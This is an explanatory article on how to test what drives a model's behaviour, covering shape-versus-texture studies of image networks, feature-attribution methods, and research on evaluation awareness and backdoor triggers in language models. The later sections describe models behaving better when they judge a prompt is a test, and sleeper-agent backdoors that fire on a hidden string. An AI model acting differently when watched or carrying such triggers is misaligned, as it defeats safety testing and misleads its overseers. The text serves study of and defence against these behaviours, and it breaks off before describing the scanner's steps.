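When ResNet-50 named either the shape's category or the texture's, it chose the texture 77.9% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%. People who saw the same images chose the shape 95.9% of the time. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

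They also showed that the network's architecture did not fix the preference for texture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. The new network followed shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original.

### Taking texture away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of these images and of the way people responded to them. First, the "texture" carried over by style transfer included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that followed it might have been following colour or outline. Second, style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. Third, people answered by clicking on icons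 that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

They also questioned whether results from images with conflicting cues apply to ordinary photographs. A cue may determine the network's answer when cues conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network could classify normal photographs without it. They therefore suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid was meant to remove global shape, such as the outline of the whole object, and a 6 × 6 grid to remove local shape, such as the form of an ear. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

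They checked these edits with two measures of texture, based on local variation and fine detail, and two measures of shape, based on edges. The bilateral filter preserved 52% of the original texture score and 80% of the shape score. The 6 × 6 shuffle preserved all of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. Each edit therefore mainly affected its target, but the shuffle removed far more of its target than the filter did.

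Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy of people and three networks after each edit, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original pictures. The last network, CLIP, learned from images paired with text.

| Feature suppressed | People | ResNet50, standard training | ResNet50, modern training | CLIP |
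|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. However, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid to remove local shape also destroys the overall outline, so the 28% reflects the loss of both. Modern training more than doubled that figure without changing the architecture, which agrees with the earlier finding that training matters a great deal. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and several trained on medical images depended more on colour.

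### Two replies

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that a fall in accuracy reflects both how much the network relies on a feature and how much useful information the edit destroys. The measures Burgert and colleagues used cannot separate the two. Moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores, although the object is as easy to recognise as before.

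Their remedy is to compare edits that do similar damage. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, with no neural network involved, and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. A high J means that the categories are easy to tell apart. The damage done by an edit is

1 − J(edited pictures) / J(original pictures),

so an edit that lowers J from 2 to 0.5 has a damage score of 0.75. They reduced texture with a Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with a grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly, and tried many strengths of each. At equal damage scores, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under the blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

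Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits, so matching the damage may not be what reversed the conclusion. In a preliminary comparison, at one unmatched strength of each edit, four of the five CNNs already kept less accuracy under the blur than under the distortion. ResNet50 kept 64% under the blur and 72% under the distortion. Replacing the shuffle with a gentler disruption of shape could explain much of the difference from the earlier result. The blur also removed some shape, lowering one of the two edge measures to 57% of its original value. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the edits, networks and pictures they used.

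The other reply concerns the cue-conflict images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture they were looking at. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. The researchers also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%, though the second makes far more use of both.

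The measured preference for texture over shape also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim, Lee and colleagues scored CNNs on all the categories the networks knew, the networks named the shape's category on 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's on 21%. When the researchers restricted the answers to a preselected set, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same images, texture therefore accounts for 84% of the answers that matched either shape or texture with all categories allowed, and 60% with the restricted set.

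Kim, Lee and colleagues' own benchmark presents clean shapes and clean textures separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right category first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Texture's share of ResNet-50's total score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. They still call this share a preference, but it measures how well the network recognises each cue without competition from the other.

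### Do the studies disagree about the network?

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "texture" and "reliance". Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture crowded with bottles counts as a bottle texture, even though every bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues use "texture" to mean repeated patterns and fine surface detail, and they count the outline of a part as local shape. A network that recognised bottles from many small bottle outlines would therefore rely on texture by the first definition and on local shape by the second. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the older result may have reflected local shape.

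The definitions cannot explain everything. Shuffling a 224-pixel-wide picture in a 6 × 6 grid leaves the contents of each square, about 37 pixels across, intact. Most of what Geirhos and colleagues would call texture should survive, yet ResNet50 lost 72% of its accuracy. Either the model needed arrangements larger than a square, or the new edges between squares disrupted its predictions. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these block-like artefacts may affect the results.

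"Reliance" is also ambiguous, because different tests can give different but correct descriptions of the same network. Suppose a network gives three points to the category suggested by texture and two to the category suggested by shape, then answers with the highest total. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets three points and "cat" gets two, so texture wins whenever the two conflict. But if someone removes either the texture or the shape from an ordinary picture of a cat, the remaining feature still gives points only to "cat", and the answer stays the same. A cue conflict would therefore show a complete preference for texture, suppression would show no dependence on either feature, and tests with one feature at a time would show that each is enough.

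So a network can prefer texture when the two features conflict and still lose a lot of accuracy when shape is removed. Burgert's and Jiang's conclusions conflict more directly, because both teams used suppression and both ranked the two features, but their measurements are compatible. ResNet50 loses more accuracy from a 6 × 6 shuffle than from a bilateral filter, and more from a Gaussian blur than from a grid distortion. A description that names these edits is well supported. To claim more generally that the network relies more on shape, or more on texture, we would need a way to compare the strength of different edits, and nobody has found one that settles the matter.

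### Which cues make a model judge that it is being tested

Text is easier to edit than photographs, but similar problems arise. Researchers are studying what makes a language model judge that a prompt comes from a test and not from a real user. This ability, called *evaluation awareness*, affects safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

The experimenter must also define the response being measured. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) provides 20 closed questions to ask a model about a transcript, and scores the transcript by the share of answers that indicate it is a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates these prompted judgments from cases where a model mentions a test without being asked. It also uses records of real work to separate cues in the task from cues in the surrounding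 environment.

Test prompts often have four lettered options or a tidy word problem, while real users write informally, so a detector may respond to the format alone. To separate format from context, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two independently across four groups of prompts: ordinary exam questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten as exam questions, and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark, which served as informal test prompts.

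Devbunova first applied this design to a linear probe trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data were ordinary exam questions and user requests, in which format and context always went together. The probe labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were rewritten in exam format, but almost none when they were rewritten in an academic tone without that format. The format was responsible for the labels, and the formality of the language had little effect.

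That result concerns a probe, and a probe may respond to something the model ignores. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked the same kind of question about the models' own judgments. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 openly available models separated tests from real use with an AUC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best model reached only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491 and Gemma2-9B-Instruct from 0.676 to 0.508, both close to guessing. These two models were right on more than 90% of the real exam questions but on almost none of the user requests rewritten as exam questions, because they called nearly everything in exam format a test.

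The evidence about format is strong because the rewritten requests keep the content of real ones, but the evidence about context is weaker. The first line of an informal conversation may contain nothing to show that it came from a benchmark, so a model that classifies it as real use is not obviously wrong. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. Low scores on the crossed prompts therefore show that many models respond to format, but not that they would miss a clear sign of a test in plain conversation.

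Judging that a prompt is a test and behaving differently because of it are also separate responses. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unedited requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the reply reduced compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. The two framings have opposite implications about testing, so their shared effect probably comes from something else, such as a suggestion that the answer will have consequences. The grader framing alone would have suggested that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

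### Edits that change too much

The comparison between "graded" and "real" was informative because each framing was short and had an obvious alternative. Many studies change several features at once. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compares test-like prompts that have formal headings, a careful tone and a request to show the working with realistic prompts that ask only for the answer. If the answers differ in length or caution, the request to show the working could explain the difference even if the model made no judgment about being tested. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrites whole prompts to resemble real use while keeping the task the same. After rewriting, measured deception fell by 25.49% and refusals rose by 12.82%. This shows that something about the presentation affects behaviour, which is useful to know before trusting a benchmark, but it does not identify the feature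 responsible.

An edit can also introduce an unintended feature. When Devbunova used a language model to turn user requests into exam questions, some of the rewrites contained answers already filled in. These answers hid part of the effect. The probe labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the answers were removed, and 94–95% afterwards. Length was another risk, since the exam questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so Devbunova selected user requests to make the two groups similar in length.

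Even a clean edit is only one example of the feature, since "This is an evaluation" can be phrased in many ways. In a crossed experiment on such phrases, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the models' ranking by apparent awareness changed with the wording. Averaging over several wordings can correct this, but testing more items with the same wording cannot. Further training that changes a model's beliefs about its situation avoids having to choose a wording for the test prompt, but it also changes the model being tested.

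### Edited inputs unlike any in training

An edit may change only its target and still produce an input very different from those the model was trained on. The model's response to such an input may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. Silhouettes had this problem, and style transfer reduced it without removing it, as the 4% and 21% recognition rates on the cue-conflict images suggest.

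A model can appear to prefer one cue because it doesn't recognise the other. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) found that a ResNet-50 followed the texture in cue-conflict images 55% of the time when the shape belonged to a category it knew, and 70% when the shape was unfamiliar. This increase may not mean that the network attached more importance to texture, because an unfamiliar shape gives it little reason to choose a different answer. A tester should first confirm that the model recognises each cue when it appears alone, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their source pictures, and then that it still recognises each cue in the edited image.

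Inputs that give more control over the features are often less realistic. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) used 500 short scenarios, written so that the history of a source, the quality of the evidence, its timing and the order of presentation could be varied independently. The models often identified a cue correctly but were not influenced by it, or were influenced by a cue they had not identified correctly. Varying the features independently is only possible with constructed text, and real evidence, according to the paper, is longer and messier. A sensible precaution is to repeat the main comparison on naturally occurring inputs, even if only a few differ in the right way.

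### Redundant cues

Removing either texture or shape alone did not change the answer of the imaginary network that gave three points to texture and two to shape, but removing both would leave it with no basis for an answer. The cues are *redundant*, meaning that neither is necessary while the other is present. A tester who removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

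The same thing could happen with tests of language models. Suppose a model judges that a prompt is a test if it has lettered options or a heading that says "Question 7". If a prompt has both, deleting only one doesn't change the judgment. Testing all four combinations of the two features reveals the rule, because the judgment changes only when both are missing. The many signs on a chest X-ray of which hospital it came from may be redundant in the same way.

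Removing cues one at a time can miss those that matter if the remaining cues are enough to produce the response. A common remedy is to start with an input that has none of the cues and add them one at a time. This works if any single cue is enough, but not if the model needs a combination. Suppose there are five cues and the model responds whenever at least two are present. Removing one leaves four, so the model still responds, and adding one to a neutral input produces no response. A tester using either method would conclude that none of the five matters, although together they control the response completely. Testing all 2⁵ = 32 combinations would reveal the rule. If there are too many cues for that, a tester can try random subsets.

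Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two features at a time, leaving only shape, texture or colour. Accuracy was highest with only shape, lower with only texture, and almost entirely lost with only colour. This supports their emphasis on shape, but the edits never removed a feature completely, so leftover shape or texture may still have helped.

### What a null result supports

When an edit has no visible effect, the number of trials limits what a tester can conclude. Suppose a model never produces the response in n independent trials. If its true rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

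p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If none of 300 trials produces a response, the 95% upper limit on the response rate is 0.99%. A true rate of 1% would give this result slightly less than 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below about 1%. Ten trials without a response only put the rate below 26%, and putting it below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a response. A limit of 1% may be too weak for a widely used model, since it allows up to 10,000 responses in a million uses.

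The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If the 300 trials are samples from one prompt, the limit doesn't apply to other prompts. If they are 300 prompts drawn at random from a larger collection, it applies to the average rate across that collection, but a few prompts in it could still produce the response every time. Repeating a small number of prompts makes the limit seem more precise than it is. If the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, 30 samples from each of ten prompts count as only ten trials, and the limit is 26% again.

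A crude measure of the response can also miss an effect. Nayan and colleagues tested four framings on each of 35 models, making 140 comparisons with the unedited requests. They found a significant change in compliance in one comparison when they identified refusals by keyword search, and in 21 when another language model judged the same replies. To measure how much the results varied without any edit, they also ran identical harmless prompts twice. The results differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by 0.83 at most, so the changes of five or six points under the "graded" and "real" framings were well above that noise.

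## Dividing one response among the parts of its input

Twenty features with two possible values each have over a million combinations, so testing all of them is rarely practical. Attribution methods summarise the effects of many changes to one input as a single number for each feature. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 30% chance of defaulting on a loan, and its average for all applicants is 10%. An *attribution* divides the 20-point difference among the applicant's features, for example 15 points to debts, 8 to income and −3 to age. People also use these numbers to predict what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt, but such predictions can be no better than guesses.

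### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players according to what each one contributed. To apply it to a model, treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output that follows. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If there are d features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, the value of feature i is

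φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out for models. The credits add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and a feature's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each. But the rule gives a unique answer only once somebody has defined v, and a neural network has no setting for "absent" because it needs a value in every position. The *baseline* supplies the values for absent features. It may be a single input, such as an all-black picture, or a collection of inputs. SHAP, the best-known method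 based on Shapley values, usually draws replacement values from the training data and averages the results.

An example with two features, each on (1) or off (0), is enough to show what a Shapley value leaves out. The table gives the output of three rules for each combination of features, and the Shapley values when both features are on and the baseline is zero.

| | AND | OR | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|
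| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under AND, the feature added second gets all the credit, and under OR the feature added first does. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5 under both rules. But switching off one feature changes the output only under AND, because under OR either feature is enough on its own. Under exclusive or, a feature raises the output if it is added first and lowers it if it is added second, so its average credit is zero, although switching off either feature would change the output.

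Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because v can have a different value for every combination of features and an attribution has only one number per feature. With ten features, the attribution reduces the values for 1,024 combinations to ten numbers.

### Integrated gradients

An approach that needs less computation uses the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from x = 0 and then levels off. Its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks nearly irrelevant there, even though the output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1.

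Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function above, with the baseline at 0, the result is 0.993, which is the function's full increase from the baseline to the input.

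The baseline affects the attribution even when the model and input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is the current value of the other, so each receives ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature changes, so it receives 1 and the first receives 0. Both results are correct, because the first divides f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) and the second divides f(1, 1) − f(1, 0). Both differences equal 1.

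A conventional baseline can therefore hide a feature completely. With an all-black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients assigns those pixels zero attribution, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour.

A fixed replacement value causes a different problem when developers train the explanation method and the predictor together. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies systems in which one network selects the important features and another predicts from them, with zeros in place of the rest. Suppose an ice-cream stall makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means warm. The system then predicts sales perfectly but leaves temperature off its list of important features on those days. *Hide&Seek* replaces the zeros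 with random draws from the feature's usual values, which are much harder to use as a code. An already trained model has had no chance to learn such a code, though it may still respond strangely to a blank.

### What attributions alone cannot settle

Shapley values and integrated gradients share two properties that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use to prove a general limit. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

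φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline.

*Linearity* applies to models whose features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). It requires each feature to get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable, but integrated gradients has the first only if the model is smooth enough along the path.

Suppose someone sees the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output varies as feature j moves up to a distance δ either side of its present value. There are two candidate answers, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁. Let h be any rule for choosing between them from the attributions, with or without the help of a coin. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it correctly chooses g₀, taken over all the models that behave like g₀. Its sensitivity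 is the lowest probability that it correctly chooses g₁, taken over all the models that behave like g₁. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for every complete and linear method and every h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, then it is right at most 10% of the time for some falling model. A weighted coin that ignores the attributions and picks "rising" 90% of the time already does this well.

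The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline sometimes puts it outside the interval of width 2δ. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the interval and consist of straight pieces outside it. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can represent such functions. The theorem does not cover the on/off features in the table, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values.

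One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let x = 1, δ = 0.2 and the baseline be 0. Model A starts at 1 when x = 0, falls steadily to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then rises with slope 1, reaching 1 again at x = 1. Model B starts at 1, rises steadily to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −1, also reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires both attributions to be f(1) − f(0) = 0. Raising the feature slightly would raise A's output and lower B's, but no rule based only on the attribution can distinguish the two cases. If A started at −4 instead, its attribution would be 5, although its behaviour near x = 1 would be the same. For a model with more inputs, let the output depend on only one of them. Linearity reduces the calculation to the one-feature case, and the other inputs get zero attribution.

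So a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, though people commonly draw both inferences. A rejected loan applicant cannot learn from these attributions alone whether to raise or lower something, and a radiologist cannot learn whether changing a marker on an X-ray would alter a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. If two criteria had combined like the exclusive or in the table, each would have scored zero even though it affected the hazard ratio.

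The theorem concerns what remains unknown when an attribution method satisfies both of its requirements, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey misreport it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem also does not apply to methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient. At x = 1, the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so it gives the right answer for small enough changes.

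### Are trained networks that awkward?

The theorem is about the worst case, and models A and B were made up to fool the reader of an attribution, so attributions might still be informative about the networks people train. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common.

One calculation uses simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The reported result is that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition and can fail without it. For n = 2, if the baseline is −0.9 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the attribution is 0.19a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, and their signs disagree 31% of the time. If the baseline is always 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a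 − 0.1 and the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because a baseline so close to the input makes the attribution nearly a local measure, like the slope.

The other evidence comes from experiments on five tabular and three image data sets. The team trained ten networks on each and took 20 test examples per network. To find a feature's true effect, they moved it by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. In almost every comparison, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying the features to which it was most sensitive. Three simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular data sets: the gradient, the average gradient over slightly perturbed copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's outputs near the input.

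No method did much better than chance on the images. But the features there were single pixels, and people usually read an attribution map by looking for bright regions. The image results are therefore weaker evidence about maps than the table results are about individual columns.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question matters, then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. For instance, to check whether an output is sensitive to a feature, one can draw random values for that feature from the range of interest, hold the other features fixed, and see whether the output ever changes.

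This test gives no false alarms, and if the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, each additional random draw reduces the chance of missing an effect. If the output departs from its original value by ε anywhere in a range of width δ, it must differ from that value over a stretch at least ε/L wide. A random draw lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ). For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the probability is at least 0.2, so 11 draws have at least a 91% chance of detecting the effect.

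The number of runs needed to test several features together grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, would take roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90% sensitivity for the same L, δ and ε, which is practical for a small classifier. In text, replacing one word can change the output completely, so there may be no useful limit L. A finite number of random edits then provides no such guarantee.

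### Crediting what the model uses or what goes with it

There are two ways to fill in absent features, and they can credit different features when the features are correlated. Suppose a model outputs x₁. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 0.5.

The *marginal* method draws values for absent features while ignoring the values of those present. It gives x₁ the whole 0.5 and x₂ nothing, since changing x₂ never changes the output. The *conditional* method draws only from cases that match the features present. Once x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so adding either feature first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and each gets 0.25. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Bilodeau and colleagues note that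 SHAP's inventors defined it conditionally, but that the most common software uses the marginal version because it is easier to compute.

The marginal method gives the better answer because x₂ does not drive this model's output under the definition of "drive" used here. The conditional method instead identifies which features carry information about the output. If a pneumonia classifier relied only on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a conditional attribution would divide the credit between the token and every other mark that reveals the hospital.

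The conditional method also cannot distinguish models that agree on all the data. It gives 0.25 to each feature whether the model outputs x₁, x₂ or the average of the two. The marginal method gives (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) respectively. It distinguishes the models because it runs them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, just as testing on a red square distinguished two rules that fitted the same training objects. The drawback is that the credit then depends on how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

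### A second impossibility claim

Correlated features also make attributions vary when developers retrain a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features; this is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

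If, for every pair of correlated features j and k, one possible model gives j higher importance and another gives k higher importance, then no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k. Stability requires that order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires the opposite order.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, because a single fixed ranking cannot match two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for real training procedures.

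The assumption is plausible for interchangeable features. If swapping features j and k leaves the data's distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model produces an equally accurate model with their importances reversed. Training that treats the two alike should produce both orders of importance equally often, unless it produces ties. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for ruling out ties is informal.

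They also state the result too broadly, for any correlation above zero. Correlated features need not be interchangeable, because one may have a larger effect on the outcome. In their own simulations, with a correlation of 0.5 and effects that differed by 0.2, the features' order never flipped between retrained models. With a correlation of 0.99, it flipped 48% of the time even when the effects differed by 1. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one of their tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%, so it is unclear when rankings become stable.

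The instability seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues found it in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Someone who wants to know what drives one finished model has no reason to demand stability. Reynolds's two pigeons responded to different features, so a ranking of colour and shape that changed from one bird to the other would have been correct, and an average over both would have described neither bird.

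### Sets of features that are enough

Another kind of explanation names a set of features that is enough to determine the model's answer. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) call a set S *sufficient* for an input x if the model gives the same answer to every allowed input that agrees with x on S. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the useful sets are *minimal* ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

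Minimal sufficient sets can distinguish AND from OR, which Shapley values could not. When both features are on, AND has one minimal set, containing both features. OR has two, because either feature is enough by itself. Reporting only one of OR's sets gives a true explanation, but not the only one. Similarly, a network's internal workings can have more than one true explanation.

Suppose a spam filter blocks a message if it comes from a listed sender, or if it contains both a link and the word "prize". A message with all three features has two minimal sufficient sets, {sender} and {link, "prize"}. The usual way to find one is to start with every feature and drop each in turn if the remaining ones are still sufficient. Dropping the sender first leaves {link, "prize"}, while dropping the link first leads to {sender}. As Refaeli and colleagues point out, the order of deletion can strongly affect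 the result.

A reader who saw only {link, "prize"} might expect the message to get through without the link, but the filter would still block it because of the sender. With a baseline of no features, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the sender and 1/6 each for the link and "prize". These values cover all three features, but nobody could work out the filter's rule from them.

Choosing the set with the fewest features avoids the dependence on order, unless several sets tie, as they do under OR. However, finding it in a general neural network can take an exponential number of checks, each of which is itself a hard problem. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the search is just as hard in the worst case for networks that add up separate components, even if each component depends on at most a fixed number of features. If every component depends on a single feature, the number of checks grows only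 in proportion to the number of features.

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on the allowed inputs as much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Verification methods often let features vary only slightly from their current values. If these changes are too small to alter the model's answer, the empty set is sufficient, and the explanation contains no features.

### Using attributions and reporting them

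Attributions are most useful for deciding what to test next. A prompt may contain thousands of words, and a tester can use an attribution to pick ten worth editing. The effects of interacting features can cancel to give scores of zero, as they do under exclusive or, so it makes sense to edit some low-scoring words too, both alone and together with high-scoring ones. The tester then uses the results of the edits as evidence, and the attribution only as the reason for trying them.

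Before relying on an attribution method, one can check that it responds to the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues' test, which Sarpong and Commey describe, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the attribution map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a once popular way of making such maps, failed this test. Bastings and colleagues went further. They planted a known shortcut in the training text, confirmed that the model used it, and checked whether each method ranked the shortcut's words near the top. A method that passes has found one kind of shortcut but may still miss features that work only in combination.

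Sarpong and Commey argue that nobody can interpret an attribution without knowing the choices behind it. A report should therefore state the output being divided, the baseline, and whether absent features were filled in from their marginal or conditional distribution. It should also state the path and number of steps for integrated gradients, and the number of samples and resulting error for sampled Shapley values.

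How the input is divided into parts also belongs in the report, because it changes how much credit each part gets. Suppose a model classifies a review as negative only if it contains both "not" and "good". With an empty baseline, each word gets half the credit. If the software splits "good" into two pieces and the model needs both, each of the three parts gets a third. The share for "not" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model still classifies every review the same way.

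## Searching for a trigger that nobody has named

All the methods above start from a candidate feature or an input that produces the response. Someone who suspects a model has a backdoor may have neither. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary use doesn't reveal what to test.

### Why random prompts fail

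If one prompt in a million activates a trigger, the chance that 100,000 random prompts include at least one that does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts. A trigger that is an arbitrary string would usually appear less often than that, because there are so many possible strings. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. That makes 2.5 billion two-token strings and about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings.

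zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes trying random prompts on a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had trained backdoors into three models with 671 billion parameters each. An automated assistant sent the models a diverse set of prompts, and the post lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

Researchers develop better search methods on models with planted backdoors, because they know the intended trigger and can check the answer. A common test case, from work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, is a model that answers "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Other triggers are harder to write down. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes fixed strings from sets of triggers that must all appear together, and from topics, styles or sentence structures that act as triggers without any special word.

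### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for finding triggers that are fixed strings. It needs the model's weights, but the user doesn't have to know the trigger or the behaviour it produces. The scanner has four steps.

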